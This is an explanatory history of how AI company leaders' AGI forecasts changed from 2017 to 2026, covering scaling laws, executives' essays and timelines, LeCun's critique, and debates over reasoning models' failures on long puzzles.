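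Lack of equipment does not explain why these companies doubted AGI. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and Sutskever estimated that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000.

### OpenAI's need for computing power

That estimate comes from emails that OpenAI (2024) published while fighting a lawsuit from Musk. OpenAI chose them to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, but they also record how its founders' expectations changed.

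In February 2016 Sutskever thought the main obstacle was a lack of key ideas. He told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than talented people. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He changed his mind for two reasons. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, so a large cluster could now do things that a small one could not. And the program OpenAI was training to play the video game Dota 2 improved as it received more computing power.

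A month later Sutskever turned this into a forecast. He expected deep learning hardware to get ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he thought, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm, and finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. That implies AGI between about 2023 and 2025 at the earliest. He thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

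Sutskever also made shorter-term predictions. He wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020, only the chatbot prediction was close to coming true. He also expected OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool an AI system, within about seven weeks, but it did not.

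The founders seem to have been sincere, because they argued in private emails as though AGI were coming. When Musk demanded initial control of a planned for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected that he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". But some of the emails may also have been sales pitches. Sutskever's forecast came with a request for far more hardware, and Musk was paying many of the bills. In January 2018 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

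Musk left the board the following month, after OpenAI's leaders rejected a merger with his car company, Tesla. That December he told Altman and the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year. He later sued OpenAI over its change from a non-profit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had violated its founding purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

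In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by its non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Almost no start-up returns that much, so a cap this high makes no difference to an ordinary one. OpenAI later explained that it wanted to remove the incentive to release something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profits.

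Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Altman had been arranging since at least December 2018 to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier. In public, both companies talked about building AGI. In private, Microsoft had a more conventional reason to invest: it wanted to catch up with Google, whatever the timeline to AGI. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large models. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because its infrastructure was not up to the task. Scott also admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the game-playing programs of OpenAI and DeepMind. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief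 to explain why he wanted the deal. The email later became public in an American antitrust case against Google.

### Scaling laws

Until 2020, OpenAI's case for computing power rested on a few impressive projects. That January, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave it quantitative support in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the correct token a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3.

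Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss follows a power law. If *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, then

*L*(*N*) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
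| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 18.7% |

The largest model in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The loss fell in the same way with more data (exponent 0.095) and with more computing power (exponent 0.050), if researchers divided that power well between a bigger model and longer training. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

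Companies could find the same formula encouraging or discouraging. They could now use cheap experiments to estimate how well an expensive model would predict text, which made a large training run much less risky. But with an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much computing power. The curve also has to flatten eventually, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, because no model can predict human writing perfectly.

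The formula also doesn't give a date for AGI. It predicts loss, and no one knew how low the loss had to be before a model could do a scientist's job. Anyone who expected the curve to lead to AGI also had to believe that better prediction brings general ability. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, gave some support to this belief. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. After being shown a few examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters was right only about half the time. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically to do arithmetic.

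### Why the curves persuaded OpenAI more than others

Researchers at Baidu found such curves before OpenAI did. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Baidu did not reorganise itself around AGI as a result. It had a search business to run, and the paper could be read as practical advice on how much data and hardware a product needed.

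OpenAI had been asking since 2017 whether more computing power would be enough to make steady progress, and it got its answer from the same kind of result. Its leaders had already changed its legal structure to pay for that power. The company had few products to protect, and many of its staff had joined because they thought AGI was possible, so it was ready to believe the curves. This readiness let it act on good evidence before larger companies did, but would also have made it slow to notice if the evidence was weak.

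A company could expect AGI without betting on language models. DeepMind had been committed to AGI for longer than OpenAI, but its best-known successes came from systems that learned to play games such as Go, and it did not announce a language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021. LeCun accepted that larger models performed better but denied that they led to general intelligence. In October 2020 he compared scaling up language models to trying to reach the Moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes, which might break altitude records, though getting to the Moon requires a different approach. Kaplan's formula does not refute him, because it covers only how well models predict text.

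### Anthropic

Several of the people closest to the scaling results left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, had worked on speech recognition in Ng's laboratory at Baidu, where he first noticed that models kept improving as he made them larger and gave them more data. He co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, as did Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, who later led the GPT-3 paper. All four were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021, along with Amodei's sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy.

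Accounts of why they left differ. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that the group had split from OpenAI over its direction after the Microsoft investment. Amodei has since denied that the investment was the cause. He told Fortune in 2023 that, after working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the group strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, with almost no end in sight, and that scaling alone would not give them good values. He has also said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. These accounts are compatible if the founders objected less to taking Microsoft's money than to how OpenAI's leaders would make decisions once they had it.

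The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. They made safety research its main purpose, but they also planned to train large models themselves, because they thought the dangers of powerful systems are hard to study without having one. The company therefore also needed a lot of computing power. In May 2021 it announced it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had backed DeepMind a decade earlier.

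## 2022–2025: short forecasts spread after ChatGPT, and the sceptics answer

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Microsoft researchers who had tested an early version of GPT-4 wrote that it showed "sparks" of AGI. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

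The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had believed in short AI timelines for years. After ChatGPT was released, they said so more openly, and people who had never agreed had to respond.

### Who signed the 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 people had signed it by then, according to Fortune (2023). The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

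The leaders of the companies founded to build AGI signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, including Altman, Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and Hassabis and Legg of Google DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, signed as chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI. Nobody from Meta, Amazon, Apple, IBM or Nvidia is among the fifty signatories the center displays on its page. The New York Times reported that LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed.

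Microsoft falls in between. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, by then its chief scientific officer, both signed, but Nadella, the chief executive, is not among the fifty. Horvitz had convened the 2009 panel that doubted any large-scale loss of control over AI.

The statement gives no date or probability, so someone who expected AGI in 2100 could consistently have signed it. It is therefore better evidence of which leaders took the idea of very powerful AI seriously than of when they expected it. LeCun objected partly because of timing, writing that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe until someone had a basic design for AI as clever as a dog. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars made a similar point.

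### How the dates moved

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | AI that exceeds experts in most domains | Conceivable within ten years |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days" |
| Altman | October 2025 | A fully automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Amodei | August 2023 | AI that resembles a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Possible in two or three years |
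| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | Possible in one to two years |
| Hassabis | May 2023 | AGI | A few years, perhaps a decade |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years |

The forecast dates changed less than the excitement about them. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, Morris (2024) reported a forecast that points to March 2030 if Altman meant 2,000 days and December 2032 if he meant 3,000, though Altman said it might take longer. OpenAI's ten-year forecast from May 2023 points to nearly the same time, 2033.

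Amodei's forecasts stayed one to three years ahead as time passed. His forecasts of October 2024 and January 2026 are directly comparable because *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI. His earliest date moved from 2026 to about 2027, based on Fortune's (2026) report that he thought such systems might appear within one to two years. This one-year slip does not show that he was wrong, because 2026 was the earliest date he thought possible, not the date he predicted.

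Altman also changed what he expected AGI to do. In December 2024 he said that OpenAI would reach it sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less". He expected the world to go on in mostly the same way after AGI, with a long continuation from there to superintelligence, Alex Heath reported for The Verge. Altman seems to have brought his AGI date forward partly by counting a smaller event as AGI. In January 2025 he made a stronger claim, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

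Later that month, rumours spread online that OpenAI had already made a breakthrough. The writer Gwern Branwen speculated that its models might have become good enough to take over AI research. Although OpenAI profits from such excitement, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but "plenty of unsolved research problems remain", as Fortune (2025) reported.

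Brown was optimistic because of o1, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. It was the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Until then companies had improved language models mainly by using more computing power in training. Now they could also use more for each answer, and Brown thought OpenAI was still early in exploiting this. This gave people who had worried that larger training runs would stop producing much better models a new reason to keep a short timeline.

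In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals are easier to check than his earlier forecast of "a few thousand days" because each is tied to a specific job and month.

### Three essays, three reasons for rapid change

The credibility of a forecast date depends on the explanation of how AI will get there. Altman and Amodei each tried to provide one, but they relied on different processes.

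In "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, Altman argued that deep learning had worked and got predictably better with more resources, because researchers had found an algorithm that could learn the rules behind any kind of data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*, he expected AI systems to work first as personal assistants and tutors and later to make scientific discoveries, provided that people built far more computing capacity. Otherwise, he argued, AI would be scarce, and people might fight over it.

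Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes Altman's answer to those who pointed out that models still made things up: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." This goes well beyond the scaling laws, which cover only how well a model predicts text. It also assumes that a model's ability to solve hard problems rises with similar regularity, and that nothing essential is missing. Altman had several years of improving models as evidence, but no formula that predicted this ability.

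Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), moved the emphasis from scale to feedback. He described three loops:

- AI helps researchers make better AI. If they can do a decade's research in a year or a month, progress will obviously speed up. He called the present stage a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people were still directing the work.
- AI earns money, which pays for more data centres, which run more capable AI.
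- Robots, once people have made perhaps the first million in the usual way, run mines, lorries and factories that produce more robots, chips and data centres.

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity if machines come to build the data centres. He says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. A million such queries would use 340 kilowatt-hours, which costs $34 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

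Altman also wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that "figure out novel insights" would probably follow in 2026, and that robots doing tasks in the real world might come in 2027. His evidence for the research loop was that scientists reported being two or three times more productive, but he cited no study. Even if those reports were accurate, a one-off tripling of productivity is not the chain reaction that Yudkowsky described, and Altman didn't estimate whether one would follow. Fortune (2025) reported heated debate about the essay on social media and suggested that new research might prove him right.

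Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), gave an earlier date than Altman but expected more friction afterwards. He rejected both the extreme view that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, which he labelled "the Singularity", and the opposite view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He thought the useful question was how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress on it once intelligence is plentiful. The limits he listed were the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherently unpredictable problems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

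His main example is biology. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or observe cells, drives more than half of all progress. He gives several reasons for thinking that talent limits the rate of such discoveries:

- A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
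- Successful projects often begin as small, poorly funded efforts, so money doesn't seem to be what was missing.

If millions of AI researchers raised the rate of progress tenfold, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century" and thinks it could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks such bottlenecks will limit the effect on the rest of science.

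The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says. His evidence on discoveries could also be explained by luck. If hundreds of laboratories try things and a few succeed, it will seem in retrospect that someone clever could have made those discoveries earlier. It is harder to explain by luck why the same people succeed repeatedly, though famous scientists also get better students and more money.

Both men expected enormous change within a decade or so. Altman expected it to come quickly mainly because AI, money and machines would produce more of themselves. Amodei attributed the speed to a very large number of good researchers, and his forecast for medicine would still hold if the feedback loop turned out to be weak.

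### Why Hassabis gave a later date

Hassabis gave a later date, although his laboratory is as old and as committed to AGI as any in the field. He expected AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, according to Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who collects such forecasts.

Hassabis gave two main reasons in interviews during 2025. He thought scaling existing methods would be necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, comparable to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Candidates included long-term planning, memory and the ability to keep learning after training. He also said the systems' abilities were uneven. A model could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems and then make a mistake in school arithmetic, which he thought a general intelligence would not do.

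Hassabis also said that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of a human, including the ability to invent a scientific theory. He suggested training a system only on what physicists knew in the early twentieth century and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did. Most people could not do this, so the test is closer to Amodei's "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" than to Altman's AGI that hardly changes anything.

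At Google's developer conference in May 2025, an interviewer asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin, Google's co-founder, said before, and Hassabis said just after. Legg still gave even odds of AGI by 2028, as he had in 2011. The forecasts of Google's and OpenAI's leaders therefore overlapped a good deal and differed by a few years, much less than either company differed from IBM.

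### Meta adopts the goal

In the 2010s, Zuckerberg talked about using AI to recognise speech and diagnose disease. In January 2024 he announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and to release it for anyone to use, if it could do so responsibly. Meta would own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of that year, roughly twenty times the number of chips Sutskever had estimated for Facebook's laboratory in 2017.

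He gave The Verge two reasons. Meta had concluded that the products it wanted to build, such as capable assistants, required general intelligence. He also said that the best researchers wanted to work on the most ambitious problems, so a company without such a goal would struggle to hire them. He gave no date for achieving general intelligence.

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. Two months later the company paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune reported Altman's claim that Meta was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff with signing bonuses of $100 million. At the end of July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", that the improvement was slow but undeniable,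 and that superintelligence was now in sight. *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026) groups the remark about self-improvement with the claims of Altman and Musk.

Zuckerberg wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals who hoped to automate all valuable work. The plan fits a company that makes its money by showing advertisements to people who use its apps. Within eighteen months of adopting AGI as an aim, Meta was claiming early signs that its AI systems were improving themselves, although its best models had fallen further behind its rivals'. Competition over products and researchers therefore explains the change better than a technical lead does.

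LeCun's views did not change with the company's. From mid-2025 he reported to Wang, a 28-year-old whose new division was building the kind of model LeCun considered a dead end. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in the research lab LeCun had founded. In November he announced that he was leaving to start a company based on his own approach.

### LeCun's argument against language models

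LeCun does not think that human-level AI is impossible, or even necessarily very far off. In March 2024 he expected it to take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade" and noted that this roughly matched Altman's few thousand days, though he thought it could take far longer. He disagrees with Altman mainly about the route. His case, which he set out in many talks and interviews, runs as follows:

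1. Text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That makes 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or a little over 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model trains on about as much data, but a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. A child learns in four years that unsupported objects fall, and doesn't learn it from reading.
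2. Errors accumulate. A language model produces one token at a time, and each depends on those before it. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially.
3. Such a model does not plan. A person who wants to move a table imagines what will happen if they push it, and chooses accordingly. LeCun thinks this takes a "world model", which predicts the consequences of actions.
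4. More text and larger networks will not supply any of this. Researchers therefore need a different design, which learns from video and other sensory data, predicts in terms of abstract features instead of individual pixels, and searches for actions that lead to a goal.

The point about data shows that children learn very efficiently from a rich source. It doesn't show that vision is necessary, since people born blind also grow up intelligent. Developers now train models on images and video as well as text. LeCun can reply that touch and hearing also carry a lot of information, and that language models still need far more words than any child hears. But a company with enough text and money may not need its models to learn efficiently.

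The point about errors is easier to test. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) adopted LeCun's assumptions and calculated how many steps a task can have if a model is to complete it half the time. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, the answer is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 690 at 99.9% and 6,900 at 99.99%. So although long tasks can look hopeless at a given accuracy, a small gain in accuracy can make much longer ones feasible. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly register on an ordinary test, but it would make the feasible task ten times as long.

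They also measured what real models do. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached, then named words from the list and asked it to keep a running total of their numbers. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, even the best model they tried in this part of the study, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each step also declined as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, later mistakes became more common, even in larger models. LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, so in that respect it underestimates the models' errors.

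But reasoning models were largely immune to the effect. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues argue that errors do accumulate, but that training and extra computation while answering can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. LeCun's calculation is weak where it assumes that a model cannot correct its mistakes, because a model that writes out its working can check it.

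Altman preferred to argue from results. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2024) reports that he asked whether people would still want to say "it's just predicting the next token" once a model could prove unproven mathematical theorems. AI systems have since proved such theorems, which is strong evidence against the view that language models can only recombine what they have read. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim about the physical world, because proving a theorem does not require knowing how physical objects move.

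By late 2025 some people who had relied on scaling were also expressing reservations about it. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, said in November that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was beginning again. He thought models generalised much worse than people. He expected a system that could learn as well as a human to arrive in 5 to 20 years, a much less urgent forecast than the one he had sent Musk in 2017.

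### Microsoft, IBM and Amazon

The leaders of the other large companies mostly judged AI by what it did for their existing customers, but they reached different positions.

In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella proposed judging AI by economic growth. He dismissed companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that if AI was comparable to the Industrial Revolution, the world economy should grow at about 10% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%, a typical rate for a rich country.

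The main attraction of Nadella's test is that no company can pass it by choosing a convenient definition. Its drawback is that an AI able to do any office job might take years to show up in economic growth, as electricity in factories did. The test would therefore detect transformative AI but miss AGI that had only just arrived. A demanding test also suited Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI tied some of its rights to the declaration of AGI.

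Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. That December he said that AGI was plausible within two to five generations of hardware, each taking 18 to 24 months, or three to ten years in total. He did not think existing chips could achieve it. A few weeks earlier Altman had said, as quoted by Lockwood, "we believe it is achievable with current hardware".

In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He meant systems that far exceed people at particular tasks, such as diagnosing disease, but stay within set limits and have little autonomy. As an early example he cited a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors working without reference books or colleagues. He proposed not to build a system designed to keep getting smarter than its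 makers, and asked how anyone could contain one.

Suleyman's position is more a choice about what to build than a forecast. It assumes that Microsoft can get most of the benefits from limited systems. If customers prefer a rival's more autonomous systems, Microsoft will have to accept lower sales or drop the limits.

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, gave the lowest estimate, telling The Verge's Decoder podcast at the start of December 2025 that the chance of currently known technologies leading to AGI was between 0% and 1%. Like LeCun, he thought language models lacked something. He suggested combining them with explicit stores of knowledge, but even then he said only "maybe". He was enthusiastic about existing AI, which he expected to add trillions of dollars to business productivity.

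Krishna also estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion. At that price, the roughly 100 gigawatts that companies had announced would cost $8 trillion, and the companies would need some $800 billion a year in profit just to cover the interest. He added that they would have to replace the chips after about five years. This is an argument that investors will lose money, and it could be right even if AGI arrives. It supports his probability estimate only indirectly, by suggesting that the companies may run out of money before they find what is missing. He gave little argument for the probability estimate itself, and a range that stops at 1% leaves very little room for error about a field that had surprised most of its own experts since 2022.

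Amazon used the term AGI but adopted little of the theory associated with it. It named one of its main AI teams after AGI in 2023, and in December 2024 it opened a laboratory in San Francisco to build agents that operate web browsers and other software. David Luan, who led the laboratory, described AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they wanted on a computer. In June 2025 the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 services and applications using generative AI. He expected the company to need fewer office workers within a few years, a prediction that did not depend on superintelligence, and he gave no view about superintelligence.

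### Apple's puzzles

Apple's leaders said almost nothing about AGI, so when the company's researchers published a critical paper in June 2025, many readers took it for Apple's opinion. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) had six authors, and the first did the work as an intern. Two months after it appeared, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told employees that AI was as big as the internet or bigger and that Apple had to win at it.

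The researchers wanted to know whether reasoning models really reason or repeat patterns from their training. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

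The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds solved almost none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When the researchers supplied a correct method for the model to follow, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

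In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, Alex Lawsen raised two main objections. The first was that long solutions might not fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. The second was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models as failing when the puzzles were unsolvable. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the second objection too.

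The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases from a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But the models had mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Output limits explain little in the remaining Tower of Hanoi cases, because a typical attempt at eight disks went wrong after about 40 of its 255 moves. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. Some did break off "to avoid making this too long", but that doesn't explain an illegal move near the beginning. The 2025 paper *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and found no truncated answers, which also counts against the objection about output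 limits.

Lawsen's better argument came from a different test. He asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a standard program for this puzzle is probably in the training data, so writing it out shows little about reasoning. That is fair, but it also means that the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model can find a method, though it is a good test of whether the model can carry one out thousands of times without a mistake.

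A sudden collapse is also what small, steady errors would produce. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects itself:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model is equally good at every size, but its score drops from 77% to 2% when four disks are added. River Crossing is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake there after about four moves, so it probably failed to work out what the rules required. Shojaee and colleagues suspect it had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

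Five months later a team mostly from the technology company Cognizant solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) assigned each move to a fresh copy of a small, ordinary model. They asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). With *p* at 99% and a lead of three votes, a million-move solution has about a one-in-three chance of being perfect. A lead of four raises that to about 99%.

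The experiment shows that a high error rate over a long task is partly an engineering problem, which companies can address without inventing a new kind of AI. It did not test whether a model could have planned the task, because people had divided it into steps in advance.

The collapse has persisted in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. Accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than half, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching, because they think genuine reasoning should get worse gradually. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi raises the chance of getting one move right to the power of the number of moves, so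 it also predicts an abrupt fall, however the model arrives at each move.

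## January–November 2026: executives say the singularity has begun

In 2025 Altman put the word "singularity" in the title of an essay, but few other executives used it to describe the present. In January 2026 Musk said that "we have entered the singularity". By October, Altman, Hassabis, the founders of the payments company Stripe and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said the same or something close to it, though the speakers meant quite different things. Kahn (2026) collected the statements for Fortune in *Welcome to the singularity*.

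| Speaker | When in 2026 | Wording | Sense | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | January and July | "We are in the Singularity" (July) | Unspecified | The July post answered one about recent AI advances |
| Hassabis | May | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | The era around the arrival of AGI | Agents and coding tools that work, faster science and mathematics |
| Altman | July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | A gradual transformation, going by his 2025 essay | Superintelligence seemed a distant dream ten years ago |
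| Stripe | August | 1 January "marked the beginning of the singularity" | A large change in long-run trends | More new companies, earning more |
| Clark | October | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | AI results in mathematics, biology, robotics and software |

### Hassabis in January and in May

In January 2026 Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in Davos that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). He still thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, and he added learning from a few examples to the abilities he had listed as missing in 2025. Amodei, also at Davos, predicted that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two.

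Four months later Hassabis closed Google's developer conference with the line about the foothills. According to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said a few hours afterwards that "we debated it back and forth" and that he had wanted to be "authentic" about his thinking on AGI. He didn't say who had argued against the line, but when he spoke at Stanford that week, the university's president suggested that Google's press team might not have been thrilled. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis admits that his terms were "a little bit provocative" and says he chose them partly to make governments and economists prepare.

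The two statements are compatible. McDowell (2026) published the Stanford conversation, in which Hassabis explained that by "singularity" he meant the era in and around the arrival of AGI. The foothills metaphor describes a time before that arrival, when systems can still lack important abilities. Hassabis also said there was a lot more work to do.

His dates did move, however. In January he gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade and put it five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036. At Stanford he said 2030, plus or minus a year. The middle of his range came forward by about three and a half years, and the range shrank from five years to two. He explained that agents had started to be useful and that several things he had expected later had come together. In the same conversation he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain". The progress he described supports an earlier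 date but hardly justifies a narrower range, since he had named no breakthrough that filled the gaps he listed in January.

Hassabis also did not claim that an intelligence explosion had started. He told Axios that the industry had reached only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. (He made all these remarks as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Kahn's November article calls him its chairman.)

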